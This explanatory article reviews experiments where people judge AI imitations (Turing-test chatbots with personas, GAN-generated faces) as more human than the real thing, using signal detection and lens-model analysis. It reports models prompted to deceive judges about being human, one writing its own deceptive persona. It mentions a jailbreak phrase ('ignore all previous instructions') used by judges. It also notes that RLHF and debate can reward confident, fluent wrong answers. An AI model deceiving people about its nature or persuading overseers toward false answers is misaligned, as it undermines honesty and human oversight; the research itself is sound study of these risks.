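# When Human Judges Prefer AI Imitations to the Genuine Article

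## What it means for judges to prefer an imitation

In a blind judgement, a person assesses an item without knowing who or what produced it. Researchers have used blind judgements to compare AI output with many kinds of human work. Judges chat with strangers, look at faces, or read poems or medical answers, then decide which item came from a person, which is correct, or which they like better. They often struggle, and in some experiments they pick the AI's imitation over the genuine article (the real human-made item or the true answer) more often than they would by chance.

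People made this kind of mistake, at least in fiction, long before computers. In *The Fables of Phædrus*, the Roman poet tells of a rich man who offers a reward for new acts at the theatre. A buffoon squeals so much like a pig that the audience makes him shake out his cloak. They find no pig and applaud him even more. A countryman says he can do better, and the next day the two perform together. The countryman has a real pig under his clothes and twitches its ear to make it squeal. The audience shouts that the buffoon's imitation was much closer and orders the countryman off the stage. He pulls out the pig and tells them, "this shows what sort of judges you are."

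The contest was a flawed experiment. The audience arrived on the second day already determined to jeer, and they could see who was performing, so the squeal itself may have had little effect on their verdict. Hiding both men behind a curtain would have made the judging blind. The verdict was still wrong, because the audience was judging which sound was closer to a pig's, and one of the sounds came from a real pig. If they had been judging which man was funnier, the presence of a real pig would not have shown that they were wrong.

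### Origin, truth and quality

The same difference matters in research on AI imitations, where experimenters ask judges three kinds of question. Questions of origin are about who or what made an item, such as whether a face is a photograph of a real person or was generated by a computer. Questions of truth are about whether an item, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code, is correct. Questions of quality are about which item is better, in whatever sense the experimenter means.

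Questions of origin and truth have a ground truth, a right answer that doesn't depend on the judges. The experimenter knows which faces a computer generated, and can run code to see whether it works. A judge who picks the AI against the ground truth has made an error, even if every other judge agrees. But picking the AI is not an error when, for example, a chatbot answers a question correctly and a doctor gets it wrong.

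When judges say which work is better, there may be no fact that could prove them wrong. If readers enjoy a computer's poem more than a poet's, nothing about the two poems can show that they didn't, and perhaps the computer's poem really is better. Poetry may well have standards that casual readers miss, but showing this would take an argument about poetry, since the readers' votes can't settle the question either way.

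In practice, judgements of quality often rest on beliefs about truth. Someone who rates a medical answer as the better of two has usually assumed that it is correct. One useful check is to ask whether the judge would keep the same preference after learning the facts. A reader who likes a poem may reasonably still like it after learning that a computer wrote it, but few patients would still prefer a medical answer after learning that it gave the wrong dose.

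### Chance, and worse than chance

The simplest design puts a human item next to an AI item and asks the judge to pick the human one. A judge who can't tell them apart has to guess and will be right about half the time. With m items to choose from, chance performance is 1/m (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). An AI's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges choose the AI item, so guessing produces a win rate of about 50%. The win rate can go higher, though 50% may seem like a ceiling because an imitation that judges can't tell from the human item is already as good as it needs to be.

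In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Reversing all their answers would make them right 73% of the time, which guessing would almost never produce over many trials. The judges must therefore be responding to a real difference between the two, but they mistake it for a sign of the human. They needn't be aware of doing so; a judge might just find one of the two strangers warmer.

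The argument holds only if the score is *reliably* below 50%. Stanislaw and Todorov give two other reasons why judges can score below chance: sampling error and confusion about the responses, such as answering yes when they mean no. Sampling error shrinks with more judgements. A person guessing at 100 pairs will get between 40 and 60 right more than 95% of the time, so a score of 45 is weak evidence that a judge is doing worse than guessing, while 27 is strong evidence. Confused judges would also do badly against an easy opponent. Jones and Bergen also tested people against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and the judges correctly picked the person 77% of the time, so they had evidently understood the task.

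### Sensitivity and the readiness to answer "human"

In many experiments, judges see one item at a time and answer "human" or "AI". They prefer the imitation if they call it human more often than they call the genuine article human, so 50% is no longer the right benchmark. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), an earlier study of this kind, found that judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and actual people for human 67% of the time. GPT-4 often passed for a person, but judges did not prefer it to the genuine article. Both figures are above 50%, which suggests that the judges leaned towards answering "human" whoever they were talking to.

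Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the ability to tell items apart from a general leaning toward one answer. In this theory, every item gives the judge some impression of humanness, stronger for some items than for others, and the judge answers "human" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions that human and AI items make, measured in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the judge sets the threshold. A judge with a very low threshold calls nearly every item human, whether it came from a person or an AI.

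The formula for sensitivity is short:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of human items that judges call human, and F is the share of AI items that they call human. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose judges call 50% of the human items and 69% of the AI items human. Then z(H) is 0, z(F) is about 0.50, and d′, which is z(H) − z(F), is about −0.50. A d′ of zero would mean that the judges couldn't tell the items apart. A negative d′ means that they called AI items human more often than they did human items.

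This made-up case is close to a real one. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) measured an average d′ of −0.49 for computer-generated white faces. They coined the term "AI hyperrealism" for the pattern in which judges call AI-generated items real more often than they do real ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov also give a measure of response bias, c, which is the average of z(H) and z(F) with its sign reversed. A c of zero means no leaning, and a negative c means a readiness to answer "human". Four imaginary judges show how the two measures come apart:

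| H | F | d′ | c | What the judge is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Guessing evenly |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.28 | Calling nearly everything human |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 | Telling the items apart correctly |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.25 | Telling the items apart backwards |

The judge who calls nearly everything human passes the AI nine times out of ten but passes people just as often, so a headline giving only the AI's rate could make it sound more alarming than it is. Of the two judges with rates of 0.69 and 0.50, one has the higher rate for H and the other for F. Both lean towards "human" by the same amount, but the first favours people and the second favours the AI. The 2024 figures for GPT-4 give a d′ of about 0.34 and a c of about −0.27, so those judges could tell people from GPT-4 a little and also leaned towards "human".

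Truth-Default Theory would predict such a leaning, because it holds that people take things to be authentic until something makes them suspicious. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, cite the theory as a reason to measure d′ and c separately. Their 172 judges scored above chance on both faces and voices, so d′ is not always negative when people judge AI output.

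Results from either design can also be converted to the other. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, a judge with a given d′ will pick the human item out of a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the curve back into a proportion. For a d′ of −0.50, that gives 36%, or a win rate of 64% for the AI. Conversely, GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.87. These conversions are rough. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths particularly suspect, and an experiment that collects only yes-or-no answers can't test it.

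### Cues and the lens model

The lens model can be used to find out what misled the judges, which neither a win rate nor d′ shows. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. As *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains, the model starts from the fact that people often can't observe what they want to know. A weather forecaster, for example, can't observe tomorrow's weather and has to infer it from fallible cues such as today's temperature. These cues are the lens through which the forecaster views the weather.

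Cue validity is how well a cue indicates the answer, and cue use is how much judges rely on it. Researchers can estimate both and compare them. In an early application that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots, then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. Because that correlation could reflect poor cues, poor use of them, or both, Hammond also examined how each inkblot feature related to the test scores and to the clinicians' estimates.

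Judges make errors when the way they use a cue doesn't match its validity. They may overlook a valid cue, which loses accuracy, or rely on a cue with no validity, which adds noise. Either mistake moves the score towards 50%, but neither can push it reliably below. To score reliably below 50%, judges have to use a valid cue in the wrong direction. Miller and colleagues found that judges did this with facial proportions. The AI faces looked better proportioned than the real ones, but judges took good proportions as a sign of a real person.

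A cue's validity depends on the items being judged, so it can change even if the judges' habits stay the same. In Phædrus's fable, the theatre audience searched the buffoon and found no pig. Phædrus gives this as the reason nobody suspected that the countryman had one under his clothes, though the search was good evidence only about the buffoon. A cue that worked well among photographs of real faces may likewise become useless, or indicate the opposite, once computer-generated faces are added.

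### Where human judgement trains and checks AI

In a study of faces, the judges' mistakes mostly affect only the study's data. AI developers also use human judgement to build and supervise their systems, where a mistake can change how the system behaves.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions, then use people's preferences between outputs to train a reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The reward model predicts human approval and takes the place of the raters, the people developers pay to label outputs.

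*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The formula has no separate term for whether an output is true. If raters reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, a reward model that fits their choices well will score that kind of answer higher, and training will push the language model towards it.

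Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves, such as reviewing a program too long for anyone to read closely. Many of these methods give a human judge help, often from another AI system, and let the judge make the final decision. They work only if the help moves people towards right answers more than towards persuasive wrong ones.

In debate, one of these methods, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can reach an answer they couldn't have worked out alone. But if judges take confidence and fluency as signs of truth, the system arguing for the false answer can win by being more confident and fluent.

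## A chatbot chosen as the human more often than the human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, who both try to convince the judge that they are the human. If judges can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. People now call this game the Turing test. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% comes from a version run by two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, whose first results appeared in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication with longer games.

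Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. In each round, the judge questioned two witnesses, one human and one AI, in side-by-side conversations that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Messages could run to 300 characters, and the software delayed the AI's replies according to their length. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge chose one witness as the human, rated their own confidence and typed a reason. Nobody learned whether they had chosen correctly. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation, so judges typically had very little text to go on.

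The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with instructions to adopt a particular human persona and others without. Their win rates differed between the two groups of participants:

| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
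| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Only GPT-4.5 with the persona reliably beat the human witnesses in both groups. LLaMa with the persona clearly beat them online but nearly tied with them among the students, and its 56% is the average of those two results.

The students were consistently better judges than the online participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus, to test a witness. Students also asked more logic and maths questions, while online participants asked more about emotions. But the students did better with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow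 students more than two-thirds of the time.

ELIZA was there to check that the judges were paying attention, since judges clicking at random would also produce win rates near 50%. They identified it as the program often enough to make random clicking a poor explanation for the other results. But ELIZA still won almost a quarter of its games, and without the persona neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better. Some of the judges who chose ELIZA gave reasons such as the witness's sarcasm or "I don't think AI would be so rude." They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, so they mistook ELIZA, which was neither, for a person.

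### Choosing the persona

Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Both also supplied recent news and other facts that participants would know, such as the psychology courses then on offer. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with this addition.

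Jones and Bergen chose this persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, in which the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa performed best. The winning combination had therefore already been selected for seeming human. This doesn't make the 73% a fluke, because the main experiment collected new games, but the figure compares a selected chatbot with people who weren't selected in this way. This kind of selection, which can also use a computer model of the judge, favours whatever judges take for human, whether or not real people behave that way.

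An obvious objection is that the researchers did the clever part themselves by writing the persona. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to a similar persona in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment. It compares that persona with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The organisers of a 2014 contest said that Goostman passed the Turing test. Judges may have forgiven such a boy for mistakes that they would have held against an adult.

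Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions. A person also wrote ELIZA's rules, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Jones and Bergen do concede that the models' failure without the persona is significant, because the simpler prompt had already stated the goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news release about the paper, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

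The complaint matters a lot if the test is meant to measure the model's intelligence, but much less if the question is whether judges prefer imitations, because a judge who picks the AI over a person has made the same mistake whoever wrote the prompt.

### What the judges asked and what they noticed

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry.

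Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or when they tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to override a model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges did either. Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been better judges, so the figures don't prove that the tricks themselves work. Judges tended to do worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Asking what it is like to be in love may not expose a machine, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing on the subject.

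The reasons judges gave most often also differed from those most often linked to correct verdicts. Judges cited linguistic style in 27% of verdicts, with comments such as "they had a typo", and conversational flow in 23%. Many could not give a specific reason. One wrote that the AI "had human vibes" and that the real person had "human imitation vibes". The verdicts most likely to be right cited how directly the witness handled questions or gaps in the witness's knowledge. One judge correctly decided that a witness was human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know."

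In lens model terms, the cues that judges used most were not the most valid. Slang was a particularly poor cue because the persona prompt was designed to produce it. However, people can be wrong about what swayed them, and a judge who went by instinct may have cited a typo only afterwards.

The text contained better evidence. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of conversations from these games to various automatic judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable a text is, picked out the human 89% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. The original human judges had been right in 69% of these pairs when the AI had no persona and in only 40% when it had one. The persona also misled language models acting as judges. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dropped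 from 96% to 59%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%, although both are newer than the models they were judging.

So the persona changed the features that people and language models attend to, but left intact a statistical pattern that neither uses well. But GPTZero isn't a general detector of machines. It was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which the two language models identified every time.

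### Reading instead of asking

Most people who come across a chatbot posing as a person online will read its messages to somebody else and can't question it themselves. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tested this situation with what they call a displaced Turing test. They took 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which each judge had talked to a single witness, and had 109 undergraduates each read 50 of them. Half of the transcripts came from human witnesses.

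The readers were right 48.6% of the time, against 64.8% for the judges who had held the conversations. They called the most successful GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people human 58% of the time. That gives a d′ of about −0.57, slightly further below zero than the figure for computer-generated white faces. The original judges had called the same GPT-4 witness human in only about half of these transcripts, because Rathi and colleagues chose the sample to be balanced that way.

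The most obvious explanation for the drop is that the readers couldn't ask questions, but there are others. The readers were students, while the original judges were recruited through social media, and the readers may have paid less attention by the end of 50 transcripts. But their accuracy rose slightly as they went on, even though nobody told them the answers. They were also good at spotting ELIZA (85%), so they were evidently paying some attention. Many said they at first took formal language and good grammar as signs of an AI, and later came to suspect witnesses who used too much slang.

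Surprisingly, the readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the original judges, who could stop whenever they liked, probably stopped early when a witness gave itself away, so the short transcripts contained the clearest evidence. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which 251 people tried to tell real group discussions from simulated ones, found no significant effect of length.

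Rathi and colleagues also ran an inverted test, in which AI models judged the same transcripts. GPT-4 was right only 36% of the time. It called real people human in 35% of cases and the best GPT-4 witness human in 71%, so it made the same mistake as the human readers, but to a greater degree. Both sets of judges gave similar reasons, most often citing plausible answers and an informal tone when they chose "human". However, their verdicts agreed only slightly more often than chance.

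### Longer games and later models

The strongest evidence that a five-minute limit matters comes from Temtsin and colleagues, who ran 37 three-player games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. All but one of the judges identified the machine, and the researchers conclude that claims of machines passing the Turing test are unsupported. But their experiment also differed in other ways. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and its prompt told it to answer "in formal language", in up to two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors. Students would probably find another student who wrote that way odd, however long they had to chat.

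The replication by Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific for 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes, and the median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa with the persona won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

These results answer the worry that judges would pick out the person if they had a few more minutes, but they are much weaker evidence that judges *prefer* the AI. After Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses, GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's was not significantly above 50%. LLaMa was the only language model in both versions, and its win rate among online participants fell from 65% to 56%. This drop could well be chance, but it could also be the first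 sign that judges do better with more time. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more as a next step, which would help to settle the question.

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 had games of roughly that length, lasting between 30 and 100 minutes with no time limit (Segersven and Henttonen 2026, in *Cultural Competence in Context*). The model was ChatGPT 5.2, and everyone wrote in Finnish. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

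This experiment is also relevant to the complaint about personas, because the model wrote its own. The researchers described the experiment to it and asked for a suitable prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35, and advised incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional forgetfulness, with no lists and no "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model by removing length as a cue. So Bergen's doubt about whether models can figure out how to appear humanlike may already be out of date. However, there were so few games that a moderate preference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

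*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who knew the person being imitated. The system imitated one of the paper's authors, drawing on ten years of that author's private messages, and 20 friends and colleagues acted as judges. They chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. That is more than half, as one would expect, but guessing could easily produce the same result.

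### The people in the other window

A win rate compares an AI with particular people, so it depends on how human those people seem. The human witnesses in San Diego took part for course credit or a fee, and a bored person who types two-word answers may look a lot like a bot. Jones and Bergen leave the effect of incentives to future work. The same witnesses easily beat ELIZA and GPT-4o, which suggests they made some effort. But seeming more human than ELIZA takes little effort, and a half-hearted witness might manage it and still lose to GPT-4.5.

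The AI was also playing a character that had already done well with judges, while the people were just being themselves. The online participants were 39 on average, and perhaps some of them wrote careful sentences that now remind people of a chatbot. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Wellyanto and colleagues came closer to giving both sides the same job. In ten of their rounds, the system competed against one of the author's friends, with both pretending to be the author. The judges chose the system in seven. The result is suggestive, but ten rounds are far too few to show that the system was the better impersonator.

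In *The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the more basic criticism that the test measures human assumptions. Jones and Bergen largely agree, and use the point to explain how an AI could seem more human than a person. A judge can't observe humanness, so the judge compares each witness with a mental picture of how people behave and another of how AIs behave. An AI wins by matching the picture of people more closely than the real person does, or the picture of AIs less closely.

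Jones and Bergen resist the idea that the models won by superficial tricks alone. They point out that in a three-player game, the AI has to seem more human than the person beside it, not just plausibly human, and has to do so more than half the time. This shows that the task is hard, but it doesn't show that the judges were responding to anything deep. If judges treat slang as a sign of a person, an AI that uses more slang than most people could win for that reason alone. Jones and Bergen also observe, more usefully, that if two real people played each other, one would probably come across as more human because of their personality or way of writing. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate therefore doesn't put it outside the human range, since a lively and talkative person might do as well against the same opponents.

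The judges in Finland had an outdated picture of AI, which matters if that picture decides these games. They cited colloquial language as their reason in 23 of the question-and-answer rounds, and each time they took it as a sign of the human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. In one example Segersven and Henttonen give of this strategy going wrong, a judge asked both witnesses what advice they would give to their ten-year-old self, and chose the one who left out a comma and used a word like "gonna" over the one who recommended exercise and Bitcoin. Language had been the most accurate clue in earlier research, where people from outside a group tried to pass as members. Outsiders usually make mistakes in how they imitate a community's way of talking, but ChatGPT didn't.

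Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, caught a cue in the middle of going stale. They showed 3,824 people a short story and two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and each participant made a single choice. The models had no instruction to pass as human in these trials. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than people's, so length was a good cue, and participants used it well. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, and the useful differences had moved to its denser punctuation and its lack of typos. Participants made little use of those and went on relying on length. When the task was to find the human answer, d′ fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. (Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ from pairs, so these figures don't compare directly with those for items seen one at a time.)

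These judges still did not prefer the imitation, since 0.27 is above zero. That fits the San Diego results, where people also tended to choose correctly when the model had no persona. Experience seemed to help in one condition, where Zhao and colleagues asked people to find the AI's answer. Frequent chatbot users did better against GPT-5, and they had switched to the cues that still worked. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in either the 5-minute or the 15-minute games.

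## Computer-generated faces judged more real than photographs

Experiments with AI-generated faces are simpler than the Turing test. They need no questions or written persona, and the judge usually sees one picture at a time and only has to decide whether it shows a real person. In one of the best-known experiments, from 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 faces each. The judges were right 48.2% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing (recounted in Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*). Another 223 people rated the AI faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

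Miller and colleagues reanalyzed these data by race and found AI hyperrealism only for white faces. Judges had called 69.5% of the white AI faces human, but only 52.2% of the photographs of white people, which gave an average d′ of −0.59. For non-white faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, so the judges were guessing. The overall score was close to 50% because white faces made up only a quarter of the set.

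Miller and colleagues then ran a new experiment using only the white faces. Their 124 judges, all white residents of the United States, each saw 50 AI faces and 50 photographs, with no time limit. They called the AI faces human 65.9% of the time and the real faces 51.1% of the time. The average of the judges' individual d′ scores was −0.49, whereas calculating d′ directly from the two percentages gives −0.38. The face that judges most often called human, with 93% of the votes, was AI-generated, and so were three of the next four. Four of the five faces that judges most often called AI were photographs of real people.

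The researchers had removed AI faces with obvious glitches, which gave the AI faces some advantage. Miller and colleagues reply that anyone who wanted a fake face for an online profile would do the same. They also point out that the non-white AI faces in the earlier experiment had gone through the same screening, and judges did not prefer them.

### Why the AI faces look typical

Miller and colleagues base their proposed explanation on face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine put forward in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. It doesn't specify the dimensions, but one could be something like the distance between the eyes. The average face sits at the centre. Most real faces lie fairly close to it, because moderate values are common on every dimension, and distinctive faces lie further out. Faces near the centre tend to look familiar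 and attractive. They also have many close neighbours, so people confuse them with one another and find them harder to remember.

The faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One generates faces, and the other classifies faces as generated or photographed. When the second network correctly identifies a generated face, training adjusts the first to make its faces harder to detect. Miller and colleagues argue that a generator trained this way favours the most common features in its training data, so its faces should lie even closer to the centre of face-space than real faces do.

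About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were white, so the generator had far more examples for learning what a typical white face looks like than it had for any other group. Its white faces should therefore look especially typical.

Two later studies support the claim that AI faces are more typical. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, used face-recognition neural networks and found that AI faces lay closer to the centre of face-space than real ones. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, located 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and race. Both the GAN faces and a set from a newer kind of generator were slightly closer to the average than the real faces were.

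There is less evidence for the step about race. It fits the results, but nobody in these studies retrained a generator on a balanced set of photographs to see whether the difference between white and non-white faces would go away. Miller and colleagues suggest that experiment. They also checked whether the judges' race could explain the difference, since 73% of Nightingale and Farid's judges were white, but white and non-white judges made the mistake to a similar degree.

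### Which cues the judges read backwards

To find out what had misled the judges, Miller and colleagues recruited another 610 people and had each rate faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or memorability. Some of the attributes came from face-space theory, and most of the others came from what judges in the first experiment said they had looked for. The researchers didn't tell the raters that any of the faces were AI-generated, and they excluded 44 people who guessed.

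A lens model combined these ratings with the first group's verdicts. Comparing the ratings of AI and real faces gave each attribute's validity, and comparing the ratings with the verdicts showed how judges had used it. The product of the two is the attribute's contribution to the final result. In the table, negative numbers mark attributes that led judges to favour the AI faces, and positive numbers mark those that helped them to favour the real ones.

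| Attribute | AI faces compared with real ones | Judges took it as a sign of | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proportions | More | A real person | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | More | A real person | −0.11 |
| Memorability | Less | AI | −0.10 |
| Consistent lighting | More | AI | +0.07 |
| Symmetry | More | AI | +0.15 |
| Attractiveness | More | AI | +0.15 |

Judges correctly suspected faces that were very symmetrical or attractive. These were two of the three cues they used correctly, but good proportions alone outweighed all three. They made little use of how average or expressive a face was, or of image quality, though these were also valid cues. They relied heavily on smooth skin as a sign of AI, but this barely helped or hurt them because the AI and real faces hardly differed in smoothness.

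It seems odd that judges would trust good proportions but distrust symmetry, since the two usually go together. The model estimates each attribute's effect while holding the other 13 constant, so its estimate for proportion compares faces that are equally symmetrical and attractive but differ in proportion. Such pairs may be rare, and with many overlapping attributes and only 200 faces, the exact estimates are somewhat uncertain. Nobody altered a face's proportions to see whether the verdicts changed. The 14 attributes also left about half of the total effect (−0.22 out of −0.41) unexplained.

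Miller and colleagues then trained a machine-learning program on the ratings. It classified the faces with 94% accuracy, identifying 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 real ones. People can evidently see the differences between the two kinds of face, even if they draw the wrong conclusion from them. But the program had two big advantages over any single judge. It learned from labelled examples, while the judges were never told whether they were right, and the ratings it used for each face pooled the impressions of about 300 people.

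### Whether averageness misleads anyone

Averageness may explain why AI faces differ from real ones without explaining why judges prefer them. In Miller and colleagues' lens model, averageness was one of the cues that judges ignored. Dunn and colleagues also found that, for their 89 ordinary judges, how near a face lay to the centre of face-space was unrelated to whether they called it real or AI.

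Ivory and Nightingale tested most directly whether averageness causes hyperrealism. They divided their 1,200 faces into 24 groups by sex, race and source, and checked whether people judged the more average faces in each group less accurately. No group showed a significant trend, which is the main reason to doubt that averageness is the cause. A small effect is still possible, because accuracy fell as averageness rose in all eight groups of GAN faces, by one to five percentage points per standard deviation. That consistency would be unusual if there were no effect. Their measure of averageness also uses only the positions of facial landmarks, so it misses how typical a face's skin or colouring is.

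These results do not rule out an indirect effect of averageness. Typical faces also tend to look well proportioned and familiar, and judges may respond to those impressions without noticing that the faces are average. This explanation fits the lens model, but that model is based on a single set of 200 faces.

Dunn and colleagues also tested 36 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. These judges did use averageness correctly, and were more likely to call a face AI if it lay near the centre of face-space. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for ordinary judges. The ordinary judges seem to have relied on age instead, and often took older-looking faces to be real. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy further, but combining those of ordinary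 judges made no difference, because pooling can only strengthen a signal that is already there.

The ordinary judges' score of 50.7% also means that they did not prefer the AI faces, even though all the faces were white. These judges were keen volunteers with above-average face recognition. Dunn and colleagues put the super-recognisers' advantage over a more typical sample at 15%. If that means percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, almost exactly the same as the judges in Miller and colleagues' experiment. Greater motivation or ability may therefore be enough to remove the preference for AI faces and leave judges performing at chance.

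### Other generators and other photographs

The evidence for hyperrealism comes mostly from the StyleGAN family. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Ivory and colleagues used 20 faces from one of these, Adobe Firefly, along with 20 photographs. The set included Black, East Asian, South Asian and white faces. Judges called about 74% of the real faces real, but only about 43% of the AI faces, for a d′ of 0.85. They also rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, whereas Miller and colleagues had found AI faces less distinctive.

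This result shows that hyperrealism isn't a general property of AI faces, but it doesn't show which of several differences was responsible. The generator and the mix of races were different, and the judges in this experiment saw eight labelled examples and did some practice trials with feedback before they started. They also had only 2.75 seconds to look at each face, which ought to have made the task harder.

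The choice of generator may matter. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judges on faces from StyleGAN2 and from a diffusion model. At the start of the experiment, they caught about a quarter of the StyleGAN2 faces and almost 90% of the diffusion faces. There were only four of each, and all the diffusion faces came from one free online tool, so the gap is weak evidence about diffusion models in general. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people had trouble telling photographs from pictures made with ChatGPT and its image generator DALL·E, including pictures of celebrities. That is a weaker result than hyperrealism, where people judge AI faces to be real more often than photographs.

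Smooth skin is a more useful sign of a computer-generated face with some generators than with others. It was almost useless for detecting StyleGAN2 faces, but with Firefly faces, the judges who said they relied on it more were also more accurate. Ivory and colleagues suggest that image models learn from so many faces that they average away the irregularities in skin.

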